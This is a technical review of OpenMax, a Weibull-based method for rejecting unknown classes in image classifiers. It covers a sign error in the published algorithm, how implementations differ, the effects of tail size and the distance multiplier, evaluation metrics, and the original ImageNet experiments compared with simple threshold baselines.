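# Weibull-based rejection of unknown classes: sensitivity to tail size and comparison with simple thresholds

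## How OpenMax rejects an input, and the simple thresholds it competes with

OpenMax is a method that lets an image classifier reject images that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. A neural network trained to distinguish a fixed list of classes, such as a thousand kinds of animals and objects, will eventually receive an image of something not on the list. *Open-set recognition* is the task of correctly classifying images from the known classes, which are in the training data, while rejecting images from unknown classes, which appear only at test time.

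Bendale and Boult (2016) proposed OpenMax in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* as a replacement for the final layer of a trained network. OpenMax measures how far an input lies from the average training example of a class, uses a Weibull distribution (a curve for modelling extreme values) to turn that distance into a probability, and lowers the class's score accordingly.

OpenMax fits a separate Weibull curve for each class and requires choosing several settings. Much simpler rules reject an input if its best score is too low or if it lies too far from the training data. Experimental results differ on whether OpenMax outperforms these rules and on how much its settings matter. This is partly because researchers have tested different versions of OpenMax under the same name and evaluated them with metrics that emphasize different aspects of performance.

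### Why a softmax classifier never declines

A classifier for N known classes ends by computing N raw scores, the logits v₁ to v_N. In most networks they come out of a single linear layer: the network computes a vector of features φ, and a weight matrix W turns the features into logits, v = Wφ. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The softmax denominator sums over only the known classes, so their probabilities add up to 1 for any image. The largest probability is therefore always at least 1/N, where N is the number of known classes. Softmax has no output for unknown classes, so it can't assign them any probability.

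Some unfamiliar images spread their probability thinly over many classes, but Bendale and Boult point to "fooling" images that get near-certain labels even though people see no object in them. Other researchers had built these images by evolutionary search or gradient ascent. One of them gets a softmax probability of 1.0 for "baseball". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image can get a high probability for baseball just by lowering the other logits.

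The plainest remedy is a threshold on the winning probability. Maximum softmax probability, or MSP, rejects an input when

maxⱼ pⱼ < δ

for some chosen number δ. Max-logit applies the same rule one step earlier and rejects when

maxⱼ vⱼ < δ.

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) traces MSP to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel and max-logit to a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The two rules can disagree because MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 10, 6 and 1 give an MSP of 0.98, and so do logits of 5, 1 and −4, but max-logit separates the two inputs because their largest logits are 10 and 5. If unknown images tend to produce low logits for every class, the overall level of the logits helps identify them, and softmax removes that information.

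A distance threshold ignores the scores and uses position. With μⱼ for the mean feature vector of class j, it rejects when

minⱼ ‖φ(x) − μⱼ‖ > δ.

The nearest-neighbour version, KNN, replaces the class means with individual training examples and rejects x when the distance from φ(x) to its k-th nearest training example exceeds δ. These rules are applied after the classifier and don't change the predicted class of any input they accept, whereas OpenMax can.

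Bendale and Boult considered thresholding the distance directly. A single threshold for all classes was workable in their earlier work because metric learning had first put the features on a common scale. The outputs of an ordinary deep network lack that common scale. One class may form a tight cluster and another a loose one, so the same distance can be unusual for the first and routine for the second. They therefore use a separate model for each class. This is a good reason to normalise distances class by class, but a weaker reason to use a Weibull distribution in particular, since a percentile of each class's training distances would also put the classes on a common scale.

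### OpenMax step by step

OpenMax does not change the network's weights. For each known class, it averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly to get a class mean μⱼ. It then measures the distance from each of these vectors to the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances, where η is the tail size. In an example from the notes that Bendale and Boult published with their code, the network correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fit used the 20 largest distances, less than 2% of the total.

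Why a Weibull, and why only the tail? Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under broad conditions such values settle into one of a few families of distributions, much as averages settle into the normal distribution, and the Weibull is one of those families. Earlier work on "meta-recognition", which tries to predict when a recognition system has failed, had found Weibull distributions in the final scores of such systems, and Bendale and Boult carried the idea over from scores to distances. The fitted curve for a class has a shift τ, a scale λ and a shape κ. Its cumulative probability at distance d is the rejection weight:

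w = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d above τ, and 0 otherwise.

w is near 0 for an input well inside its class and near 1 for an input far outside it. The point at which w rises depends partly on η.

At test time OpenMax sorts the logits of the input from highest to lowest and revises the top α of them. The class at rank i has its own mean and its own curve, hence its own w, and OpenMax multiplies its logit by

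1 − w(α − i + 1)/α.

The fraction (α − i + 1)/α falls from 1 for the top class to 1/α for the class ranked α. With α = 10, a w of 1 reduces the top logit to zero but lowers the tenth-ranked logit by only 10%. Bendale and Boult taper the reduction because they expect the distance to give a meaningful probability only for the first few ranks. Logits below rank α are unchanged.

Whatever the revision takes away, OpenMax hands to a new logit for "unknown":

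v₀ = Σᵢ (old logit i − revised logit i)

The total therefore stays constant. A softmax over all N + 1 logits gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

OpenMax includes a probability threshold because some unknown images, such as a shark of a species outside the training set, land too close to a class mean to be rejected by distance. Bendale and Boult rely on low confidence to reject these. In their illustrations, a fooling image that softmax called a baseball with probability 1.0 drops to 0.00 under OpenMax, while a real baseball stays at 0.94. A photograph of rocks, which the network also takes for a baseball, goes from 0.15 to 0.17. The distance didn't help there, and only a threshold on the probability could reject the image. Since OpenMax already contains something very like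 MSP, comparing the two mainly shows what the distance adds.

Bendale and Boult suggest choosing ε, η and α by a grid search over training images plus a sample of open-set images, keeping the values with the best F-measure. The open-set images are known unknowns, meaning examples from outside the known classes that are available before testing. Their stated aim is a rough calibration of scale, since nobody can tune on the unknowns that will appear later. This tuning affects the fairness of a comparison with MSP, which also needs its one threshold set, because OpenMax has more parameters that can benefit from the same sample.

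### The error in the printed algorithm

A reader who implements OpenMax straight from the paper will get something that works backwards. Line 3 of Algorithm 2, the line that computes the multiplier for the class at rank i, reads in the published version

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τ‖/λ)^κ).

The exponential here is the complement of the Weibull's cumulative probability, so it is close to 1 for an input near the class mean and close to 0 for a distant one. With α = 10, the multiplier for the top-ranked class is about 1 − 9/10 for a typical image, so the printed line cuts the correct logit to about a tenth. For an image far from every class mean, the multiplier is 1 and the logit doesn't change. With α = 1, the fraction (α − i)/α is zero and the line has no effect at any distance.

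The line also contains a smaller mistake. It subtracts the shift τ, a single number, from the input x, whereas the accompanying text uses the distance between the input and the class mean.

The text leaves little doubt about the intention, since Bendale and Boult describe line 3 as the Weibull cumulative probability of the distance, and the method is meant to reject inputs far from the known ones. The preprint that Bendale and Boult (2015) had posted under the same title contains the same line, so the error did not come from the conference's typesetting. The same confusion appears in the proof of their Theorem 1, which takes 1 − ω to fall as distance grows. That is true of the printed line, but the next step of the algorithm needs the opposite, because it computes the logit for "unknown" as the sum of vᵢ(1 − ωᵢ), which ought to grow with distance.

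*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) repeats the slip when it restates OpenMax before extending it. One line of its equation refers to the Weibull cumulative function by name, but the next line gives only the exponential, which is one minus that function.

Working code uses the correct form given above, 1 − w(α − i + 1)/α. The independent implementation that Hassen and Chan published in *OpenNet* calls libMR, the Weibull-fitting library that Bendale and Boult distribute with their own code. It builds the list of weights (α + 1 − i)/α, multiplies each by the w that libMR returns for the class, and subtracts the product from 1. This also fixes the α = 1 case, where the top logit now gets the full factor 1 − w.

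### A worked example

Suppose a network produces logits of 10, 6 and 1 for three known classes, A, B and C, and α = 1, so that OpenMax revises only the top logit. MSP is 0.98, and any ordinary threshold accepts the input as class A. OpenMax's decision depends on w, the rejection weight for class A.

| w | Logits after revision (A, B, C, unknown) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of "unknown" | Outcome |
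|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | class A |
| 0.5 | 5, 6, 1, 5 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 | class B |
| 0.7 | 3, 6, 1, 7 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.72 | rejected |

In the middle row, the input lies unusually far from class A, and OpenMax relabels it as class B, assigning that class a probability of 0.57. It does so without checking whether the input is near the mean of class B, because with α = 1 the second logit is not revised. OpenMax would reject the input only if ε were above 0.57.

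With α = 1 and positive logits, the runner-up overtakes the leader once w exceeds 1 − v₂/v₁, and "unknown" overtakes the runner-up once w exceeds v₂/v₁. For logits of 10 and 6, the input is therefore assigned to the runner-up when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the runner-up's logit is less than half the leader's, the prediction changes directly from the leading class to "unknown" at w = 0.5. Bendale and Boult noticed in their plots that the probability of a lower-ranked class can rise when OpenMax partly rejects the leading class.

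A larger α mostly fixes this. With the same logits, α = 2, and w = 0.5 for both A and B, class A falls to 5 as before. Class B loses a quarter of its logit and falls to 4.5. The "unknown" logit is then 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.73 and rejects the input. With the smaller α, it labeled the same picture B, at the same distance from class A.

The extra revision does very little harm to an image that really belongs to class A. Such an image probably lies far from the mean of class B, so suppose its w is 0 for A and 1 for B. The logits become 10, 3 and 1, with 3 for "unknown", and class A gets a probability above 0.99, higher than under softmax.

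OpenMax multiplies logits, so its output depends on their zero point, which softmax training doesn't fix. Adding 10 to every logit in the example leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but at α = 1 and w = 0.7 the revised logits become 6, 16 and 11, with 14 for "unknown". Class B now wins with a probability of 0.88, whereas OpenMax previously rejected the input. Two networks with identical softmax probabilities can therefore produce different OpenMax results, even with identical rejection weights.

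### What different implementations compute

The name "OpenMax" covers programs that differ in at least two consequential ways, and both go back to ambiguities in the original.

Implementations differ in the space where they measure distances. Bendale and Boult use the logits, which are the outputs of fc8, the layer with one output per class in AlexNet, the network they used. They call it the "penultimate layer", which most readers today would take to mean the features, but their notes on the code make clear that they meant fc8. Hassen and Chan also measure distances on a vector with one entry per class, as does the version in pytorch-ood, an open-source library of detection methods (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*). Bisgin and colleagues instead measure cosine distance on the features, before the last linear layer, and multiply it by an adjustable factor m (κ in their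 notation) before fitting the Weibull.

Computing distances on features instead of logits can change what OpenMax detects. When the feature vector has more entries than there are classes, many different feature vectors produce the same logits, and only a distance on features can distinguish them. But that distance also reflects variation unrelated to class, so neither choice is better in theory.

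The other difference is in the final score. The original procedure makes a yes-or-no decision with two grounds for rejection. Most benchmarks require one score per input so that they can vary the threshold. Hassen and Chan use the probability of "unknown" as this score, and pytorch-ood also takes its outlier score from the "unknown" output. Bisgin and colleagues keep the revised probabilities of the known classes and threshold the highest. They argue that the "unknown" probability adds no information because all the probabilities sum to 1, so when it is large, the known-class probabilities must be small.

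That argument holds in only one direction, as they observe, because a small "unknown" probability doesn't guarantee that any known class has a large one. The two scores can therefore rank inputs in opposite order. The input in the middle row of the table has a highest known-class probability of 0.57 and an "unknown" probability of 0.21. An input with three equal logits of 3 and a w of 0 is completely ambiguous between the classes, so its highest known-class probability is only 0.33, yet its "unknown" probability is just 0.02. The first input is more suspicious when ranked by "unknown" probability, but the second is more suspicious when ranked by highest known-class probability. The "unknown" score largely discards the MSP-like part of OpenMax, which the known-class score keeps.

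Smaller discrepancies include the defaults, which are η = 20 and α = 4 for Hassen and Chan and η = 25 and α = 10 for pytorch-ood. Hassen and Chan's code also initializes the revised logits to zero and fills in only the top α classes, so every other known class enters the softmax with a logit of 0 instead of its own value. In the three-class example with α = 1 and w = 0.5, this produces a tie between class A and "unknown" instead of relabelling the input as class B.

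### How researchers grade a rejection method

Four measures recur in the experiments. Their definitions here assume that a higher score means an input looks more like a known class.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one.

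FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. Two methods with the same AUROC can have quite different FPR95 values, because FPR95 depends on how many unknown inputs score higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of known inputs.

CCR at a fixed FPR turns this around. CCR stands for correct classification rate and FPR for false positive rate. For a threshold θ,

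FPR(θ) = share of unknown inputs with a score of at least θ,

CCR(θ) = share of known inputs with a score of at least θ *and* the correct predicted class.

The experimenter picks a tolerable FPR, say 10%, finds the θ that produces it, and reads off the CCR.

The F-measure combines three counts at a single threshold:

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Bendale and Boult define true positives (TP) as known images assigned the correct class, false positives (FP) as known images assigned an incorrect class, and false negatives (FN) as unknown or fooling images that the system accepts as known. Most people would call an accepted unknown a false positive, but the swap doesn't affect F because the formula treats FP and FN alike. F does depend on the mix of test images, so doubling the number of unknown images lowers it even if the classifier behaves the same on each kind of image.

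AUROC and FPR95 ignore whether known inputs are assigned to the right class. A classifier that labels only 80% of known images correctly but scores every known image above every unknown one has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0, although its CCR cannot exceed 80% at any threshold. Whether the F-measure reflects classification errors depends on how it is defined. Bendale and Boult's definition counts misclassified known images against the method, whereas an F-score that treats all known classes as one measures only detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), lists F-scores with AUROC among the measures that evaluate detection separately from classification, and gives CCR at a fixed FPR as an example of a joint measure.

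The distinction matters little for MSP, max-logit and distance thresholds, because they never change a label and so have the same classification accuracy on a given network before any inputs are rejected. OpenMax can change labels. If the input in the middle row of the table is an A, OpenMax has replaced a correct label with a wrong one, which lowers the CCR whenever the threshold accepts the input. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the input's score, so they would be the same if OpenMax had kept the label A.

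## What the Weibull fit can and cannot change

In OpenMax, the Weibull fit only converts the distance between an input and a class mean into the rejection weight w. A short calculation predicts much of the effects of tail size, the distance multiplier and the number of revised ranks, and where OpenMax could beat a simpler rule.

### Tail size is a percentile in disguise

Take a class with n correctly classified training images. Let F(d) be the share of them that lie within distance d of the class mean. The η largest distances begin where F reaches 1 − η/n, and the Weibull curve describes only those. If the curve fits well, w at a distance inside the tail is roughly the share of the tail that lies closer in:

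w(d) ≈ [F(d) − (1 − η/n)] / (η/n) = 1 − (n/η)(1 − F(d)).

Below the tail w is about 0. Setting w to one half gives F(d) = 1 − η/(2n), so the tail size fixes the percentile of the training distances at which the weight is half on. For a class with 1,000 usable images:

| Tail size η | w starts to rise at | w reaches 0.5 at | w reaches 0.9 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.8th percentile |
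| 100 | 90th | 95th | 99th |
| 250 | 75th | 87.5th | 97.5th |
| 1,000 | the closest image | the median | 90th |

In the bottom row, the "tail" is the whole class, and half of the class's own training images get a w above 0.5. Extreme value theory gives no reason to use a Weibull there, because the median distance is not an extreme value. Some tuning searches on ImageNet have still produced tail sizes about that large.

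The formula depends on η and n only through their ratio, so a fixed η puts the halfway point, where w reaches one half, at different percentiles in different classes. With η = 20, it falls at the 99th percentile in a class of 1,000 images and at the 90th in a class of 100. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, it would be at about the 99.8th. The halfway point can also differ between classes of the same size, because n counts only the images that the network classifies correctly. If two classes have 1,300 photographs each and the network classifies 1,200 of the first correctly but only 400 of the second, the halfway points are at the 99.2nd and 97.5th percentiles. The class with more errors therefore gets the stricter boundary. Setting η as a fixed fraction of n would avoid this.

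In the example with logits of 10, 6 and 1, the tail size η can change the decision. With α = 1, OpenMax keeps class A while w is below 0.4, switches to class B between 0.4 and 0.6, and rejects the input above 0.6. Suppose the image is at the 99th percentile of class A's distances, with n = 1,000. At η = 10, w is 0 and the image stays in class A. At η = 20, w is 0.5 and OpenMax relabels the image as B. At η = 100, w is 0.9, the logits become 1, 6 and 1 with 9 for "unknown", and OpenMax rejects the image, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.95. The switch from B to rejection occurs at η = 25, so of the two common defaults, 20 gives class B and 25 is on the boundary between B and rejection.

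By the formula above, choosing the tail size η amounts to choosing a threshold, though η is arguably easier to reason about because it is a share of the training images instead of a probability. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which applies OpenMax to drone radio signals, contrasts OpenMax with methods that need a manually fixed confidence threshold. Its version still requires choosing η, which is the only parameter it tunes, on validation data, to balance accuracy on known and unknown classes.

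### The fit does not reorder inputs within a class

The Weibull cumulative probability never falls as distance grows. Bendale and Boult use this to prove that OpenMax limits how far an input can be from the training data and still receive a known label. It also means that w ranks inputs assigned to the same class in the same order as the raw distance does. If an unknown image lies closer to the class mean than a known one, no choice of tail size will give the unknown image the higher w.

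Ties are the exception, and they usually lose information. With η = 20 and n = 1,000, every input below the 98th percentile of distance gets a w of about 0. An unknown image at the 95th percentile then gets the same w as one at the median, although the raw distance would separate them. Inputs also tie once ((d − τ)/λ)^κ passes about 37, because w then rounds to exactly 1 in double-precision arithmetic. A larger tail shrinks the flat region near 0, which could improve AUROC even for a user who doesn't care about the halfway point.

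Changing the distance measure does change the order. Cosine distance, which Bisgin and colleagues use, depends only on the direction of the feature vector. As van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, this means OpenMax ignores the vector's length, which they treat as one of the main clues that an image is unfamiliar. A vector that points in the direction of a known class but is unusually short gets a w near 0, and only its lower logits can show that the image is unfamiliar. They add that no method applied to an already trained network can separate known and unknown images where their features overlap.

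OpenMax could therefore improve on a raw distance in only two ways, by putting classes on a common scale and by combining distance with the logits.

The common scale is worth having, but a per-class quantile threshold provides one too. It rejects an input when fewer than a share q of the training images in the predicted class lie farther out:

1 − F(d) < q.

Now suppose someone ignores the logits and simply rejects when w exceeds a cutoff c. Rearranging the formula for w, that means rejecting when

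1 − F(d) < (1 − c)η/n.

This is the quantile rule with q = (1 − c)η/n. For a class of 1,000 images, a tail of 20 with a cutoff of 0.5 and a tail of 100 with a cutoff of 0.9 both reject the images farther out than 99% of the class. A change in c can undo a change in η as long as both cutoffs fall inside the fitted tail.

Bendale and Boult considered a rule of this kind, in which the user sets a threshold so that, for instance, 90% of the training data has almost no chance of rejection. They decided against it because the right absolute threshold depends on unknowns that nobody has seen, and preferred OpenMax's continuous adjustment of the logits. The objection is sound, but it also applies to OpenMax, because the right η and the right probability threshold ε depend on the same unseen inputs.

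A fitted Weibull curve can extrapolate beyond the training distances. The empirical F equals 1 for everything beyond the farthest training image, so the quantile rule treats an image just past that distance the same as one far past it. The Weibull curve still ranks these images by distance until it saturates. It also smooths over gaps in a small class, where an empirical 99th percentile may depend on a single unusual photograph. But dividing each distance by the class's own 95th percentile would also keep the ranking beyond the farthest training image, without fitting a curve, so extrapolation is at best a modest argument for the Weibull.

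Combining distance with the logits is the more distinctive part. With α = 1 and positive logits, w must exceed both 1/2 and v₂/v₁ for "unknown" to win, so OpenMax rejects the outermost

[1 − max(1/2, v₂/v₁)] · η/n

of the class. For η = 20 and n = 1,000 this is 1% when the runner-up is weak, 0.8% for logits of 10 and 6, and 0.2% for logits of 10 and 9. OpenMax is then a per-class quantile threshold whose strictness depends on the logits, and with α = 1 it depends on them the wrong way round: a close runner-up normally signals doubt, yet here it makes rejection less likely. The threshold ε and a larger α can both compensate.

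If OpenMax outperformed MSP alone, that would not show that the Weibull fit is useful. A cleaner comparison would pair MSP with a per-class distance quantile and tune both on the same data as OpenMax.

### The distance multiplier and the gap between training and test

Later OpenMax code adds the distance multiplier m, and its effect depends entirely on where the code applies it. If it scaled both the training distances and the test distances, the multiplication would largely cancel, just as measuring everything in centimetres instead of metres would change no decision. (The cancellation is exact only if the fitting library's internal shift scales too.)

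Bisgin and colleagues and van den Bergh and colleagues take the multiplier from VAST, a software package from Bendale and Boult's laboratory. Their equations multiply the distances between a class's training images and its mean, then fit the Weibull to the largest results. Neither paper describes scaling the distance of a test image. Bisgin and colleagues also explain why their search chose values above 1 by saying that the training distances "need to be raised" to fit the validation and test data, which makes sense only if the test distances are not scaled. However, both papers say that the factor allows "more compact class representations", which conflicts with scaling only the training distances, because a multiplier above 1 would then make each class region larger. The phrase would fit a multiplier below 1. The Extreme Value Machine, a related method that fits Weibulls to distances *between*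 classes, uses such a multiplier, with a default of 0.5 for computing "margin distances", according to the description of its code on PyPI, the Python package index.

On the fitting-only reading, a test image at distance d gets the w that an image at d/m would have had without the multiplier. The weight therefore reaches one half at

m · Q(1 − η/(2n)),

where Q(p) is the training distance at quantile p. Raising η pulls this point inwards and raising m pushes it back out. For an invented example, let a class's 1,000 training distances follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.20 and a 99th percentile of 0.44:

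| Tail size η | Multiplier m | Distance where w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The tail sizes in the first and last rows differ by a factor of fifty, but the halfway point is the same and only the slope differs. The small tail lowers the logit over a narrow range of distances, while the large one lowers it gradually over a wide range. A tail size reported without its multiplier is therefore a poor guide to how readily a system rejects. The grid that Bisgin and colleagues searched contained multipliers of 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3 but not 1, so their large tails always came with a wider class region. pytorch-ood has no multiplier, so someone who copied a tail size of 1,000 into it would be using a setting much closer to the middle row.

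Training distances need raising because they come from the same images the network was trained on. Those images tend to lie closer to their class means than new images of the same class do. The percentiles in the first table are computed from training distances, so a known test image's distance can easily exceed them.

Suppose that known test images in the invented class lie 1.5 times as far out as the training images. The training set's 99th percentile, 0.44, is then only the 87th percentile of the test distances, so a tail of 20, meant to give 1% of the class a w above one half, gives 13% instead. Setting m = 1.5 restores the intended 1% by moving the halfway point out to 0.66, past the training data. A smaller tail cannot do this, because in this distribution a halfway point of 0.66 would require a tail of less than half an image.

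Using a single m assumes that the gap is proportionally the same in every class, which seems unlikely when some classes are harder or smaller than others. Taking the quantiles from held-out known images would remove the need for m, but ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, too few to locate a 99th percentile without fitting a curve. Sharing a curve or a scaling factor across classes would be one solution.

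### Why α should matter little, and when it might not

The class at rank i contributes

vᵢ · wᵢ · (α − i + 1)/α

to the "unknown" logit. Going down the ranks, both vᵢ and the last fraction shrink. Once the remaining logits are close to zero, revising more of them moves almost nothing, and the only effect of a larger α is to weaken the taper slightly for the ranks above. At rank 2, for example, the fraction goes from 0.9 at α = 10 to 0.95 at α = 20. Bendale and Boult give the small size of the lower logits as the most likely reason why values above 10 made almost no difference in their network.

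The argument fails if the lower logits are not small. An ordinary image of class A lies far from the means of most other classes, so its w for those classes can be close to 1. For example, suppose there are ten classes and an image has a logit of 10 for A and 3 for each of the other nine. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that w is 0 for A, because the image is typical of that class, and 1 for the rest. With α = 3, the "unknown" logit is 3 and OpenMax accepts the image. With α = 10, the contributions from the other nine classes add up to 13.5, which exceeds A's logit of 10, so OpenMax rejects the image.

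If all the other revised logits equal v and their weights are 1, "unknown" receives v(α − 1)/2, which grows with α. Negative logits lower the "unknown" score. Whether α matters much therefore depends on where a particular network's logits lie relative to zero. A larger multiplier or a smaller tail also reduces the effect of α, since both lower the weights for the other classes.

### Where the approximation breaks down

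Everything above assumes a good fit, but 20 points are not many for fitting a curve. When η = 20, w should reach one half at roughly the tenth-largest distance in a sample of 1,000. On average, about 1% of the class lies beyond that distance, but the true share varies between 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. Across a thousand classes, the same setting therefore produces boundaries whose strictness varies by a factor of about three through chance alone. A larger tail makes the estimate less variable, which may be one reason to prefer it, apart from its effect on where the boundary falls.

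The shift τ is also hard to estimate. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, warns that the likelihood of a Weibull with free shift, scale and shape has no upper bound. When the shape is below 1, the density at the smallest observation grows without limit as the shift approaches that observation. A program therefore has to restrict the search or set the shift by some other rule, so different programs can return different curves for the same η distances. Ecosyste.ms' *vast*, a description of the VAST package, says that the package's rewritten version of libMR may give slightly different Weibull parameters in some cases.

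libMR shifts the data and, according to PyPI's *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, keeps the transformation with the fitted model so that it can score new inputs. How far it shifts them affects the fit. Suppose that the distances in the tail thin out exponentially and that, after the shift, even the smallest of them is large compared with the width of the tail. A two-parameter Weibull is a poor match for such data, because so far from zero it leans towards small values while the tail stretches towards large ones. The maximum-likelihood fit then gives w = 0.32 at the tail's inner edge, where the formula gives 0. For η = 20 and n = 1,000 the halfway point hardly moves, from the 99th percentile to the 99.2nd. Below the tail the difference is larger in kind: if the exponential shape extends that far, even the median training image gets a w of about 0.05. The zeros in the first table are therefore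 an idealisation. A bad fit of this sort may even help the ranking a little, since inputs below the tail no longer tie.

F also does not quite describe the whole class, because OpenMax discards misclassified training images before measuring distances. Those images are probably farther from the mean than most, and similar images remain at test time, which widens the gap that the multiplier has to cover. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), a method for identifying WiFi devices from their radio signals, goes further and keeps only the training examples for which the network gives the true class a probability above a cutoff δ. If the dropped examples are the distant ones, as seems likely, the remaining distances are shorter and w rises closer to the mean, even with η unchanged.

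## The original OpenMax experiments and parameter sweeps

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a single pretrained network, the copy of AlexNet that comes with the deep-learning software Caffe, because it was open source and widely used. Even on ImageNet photographs from known classes, this network gives the correct class the highest score only about 57.1% of the time, a measure called top-1 accuracy.

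The test set had 80,000 images, of which a perfect system would reject 30,000:

| Images | Number | Origin | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 50,000 | ImageNet 2012 validation set, 1,000 classes | name the class |
| Unknown classes | 15,000 | 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet competition but not in the 2012 one | reject |
| Fooling images | 15,000 | artificial pictures, 15 for each known class | reject |

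Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had made the fooling images for *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

For the main result, Bendale and Boult used a tail size of 20 and measured the distance between logit vectors as a weighted mix of Euclidean and cosine distance. Caffe's AlexNet processes ten crops of each image. Bendale and Boult fitted a separate mean and Weibull curve for every class and crop, 10,000 curves in all, and averaged the ten resulting sets of probabilities. Averaging may reduce some of the chance variation from fitting each curve to only 20 distances.

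### How large the gain was

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595. Bendale and Boult report that this was nearly 4.3% better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) at its best threshold, with 3,450 more images handled correctly, and 12.3% better than the unmodified network, with 9,847 more.

These percentages are easy to misread as points of F-measure. They can't be, because the vertical axis of the plot they describe runs only from 0.56 to 0.60. One possibility is that they are shares of the test set, since 3,450 is 4.3% of 80,000, and the caption does use the word "accuracy". The other is that they are relative gains in F-measure. The unmodified AlexNet labels about 28,550 known images correctly and 21,450 incorrectly, and it accepts all 30,000 images it should reject, so

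F = 2 × 28,550 / (2 × 28,550 + 21,450 + 30,000) = 0.526.

OpenMax's F-measure of 0.595 is 13% higher than that, close to the reported gain of 12.3%. If the reported gains are relative, MSP's best F-measure was about 0.57 and OpenMax led by about 0.025. If they are shares of the test set, the lead was still at most roughly 0.035, judging by the axis.

Rejecting all 30,000 unknown images and no known ones would raise AlexNet's F-measure from 0.526 to 0.73. OpenMax achieved about a third of that gain, and MSP achieved about a fifth if it reached 0.57.

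The only other baseline was the 1-vs-set machine, an older open-set method. As Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) explain in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, it adds a second, parallel boundary to a linear classifier, so that a class occupies a slab of space instead of everything on one side of a line. The slab is still infinite. Bendale and Boult trained it on AlexNet's logits and got an F-measure of 0.407. This is well below OpenMax's score, but also below the 0.526 that AlexNet gets without rejecting anything, so outperforming it was not much of an achievement.

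### What their F-measure rewards

Bendale and Boult count errors on known images in an unusual way. In the pooled open-set F-measure that Geng and colleagues describe, a police van labelled as an ambulance counts as two errors, a false positive for ambulances and a false negative for police vans, while a rejected police van counts as one. Bendale and Boult count the mislabelled van as one error, and they don't make clear whether a rejected van is an error at all. Unmodified AlexNet scores 0.526 by their definition and 0.44 by the more usual one, so their score of 0.595 can't be compared with F-measures from later papers.

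Whether rejected known images count as errors also affects how cautious the best system looks. Suppose a system with an F-measure near 0.6 rejects one known image that it would have labelled correctly. To keep the F-measure unchanged, it must correctly reject about 1.4 more unknown images if rejected known images don't count as errors, and about 2.4 more if they do.

Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejects known images that the network had mislabelled, especially pictures with several objects. One photograph is labelled agama, a kind of lizard, but also contains a jeep, which is the network's top class. Rejecting such an image is sensible. But if rejected known images don't count as errors, rejecting one of AlexNet's mistakes raises the F-measure as much as rejecting an unknown image, and the test set contains 21,450 of these mistakes and 15,000 unknown images. Rejecting mistakes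 can raise MSP's F-measure in the same way. A higher F-measure is therefore not, on its own, evidence of better detection of unknown classes.

*OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on evaluation measures, proves a more general weakness of the F-score. Under a mild condition, any open-set system has a counterpart with the same F-score that accepts every unknown image, because fewer mistakes on known images can offset more mistakes on unknown ones. In this test, a network with no rejection rule, which gave a known label to every unknown and fooling image, would match OpenMax's F-score of 0.595 if its top-1 accuracy were 67.8%. Better ImageNet networks had passed that accuracy by 2016.

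### Tail size

In the paper's supplement, Bendale and Boult plot three parameter sweeps without tabulating the values. In one, they tried tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50. Larger tails move the Weibull curve inwards, so, as expected, they rejected more unknown and fooling images, but they also rejected more known images. The F-measure peaked at a tail size of 20 and fell at larger sizes.

OpenMax misclassifies or rejects some known images that softmax labels correctly. In one of the paper's examples, softmax correctly labels a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax calls it an ambulance with a probability of 0.45. In another, softmax correctly identifies a gyromitra, a type of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejects it.

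The F-measure plots for all six tail sizes η share an axis from 0.53 to 0.60, and that range also covers the effect of the probability threshold. Within this sweep, then, changing the tail size moved the score by hundredths. OpenMax's lead over MSP is also a matter of hundredths, so the effect of tail size is not negligible by comparison.

The sweep also covered a narrow range of tail sizes. In the class with 1,224 usable training images that Bendale and Boult describe in the notes to their code, the point where w reaches one half moves from the 99.6th percentile of training distances at η = 10 to the 98th at η = 50. The sweep therefore covered only the outermost few percent of each class. A tail size of 20 did better than 50 on this network and test set, but the sweep provides no evidence about tails of several hundred.

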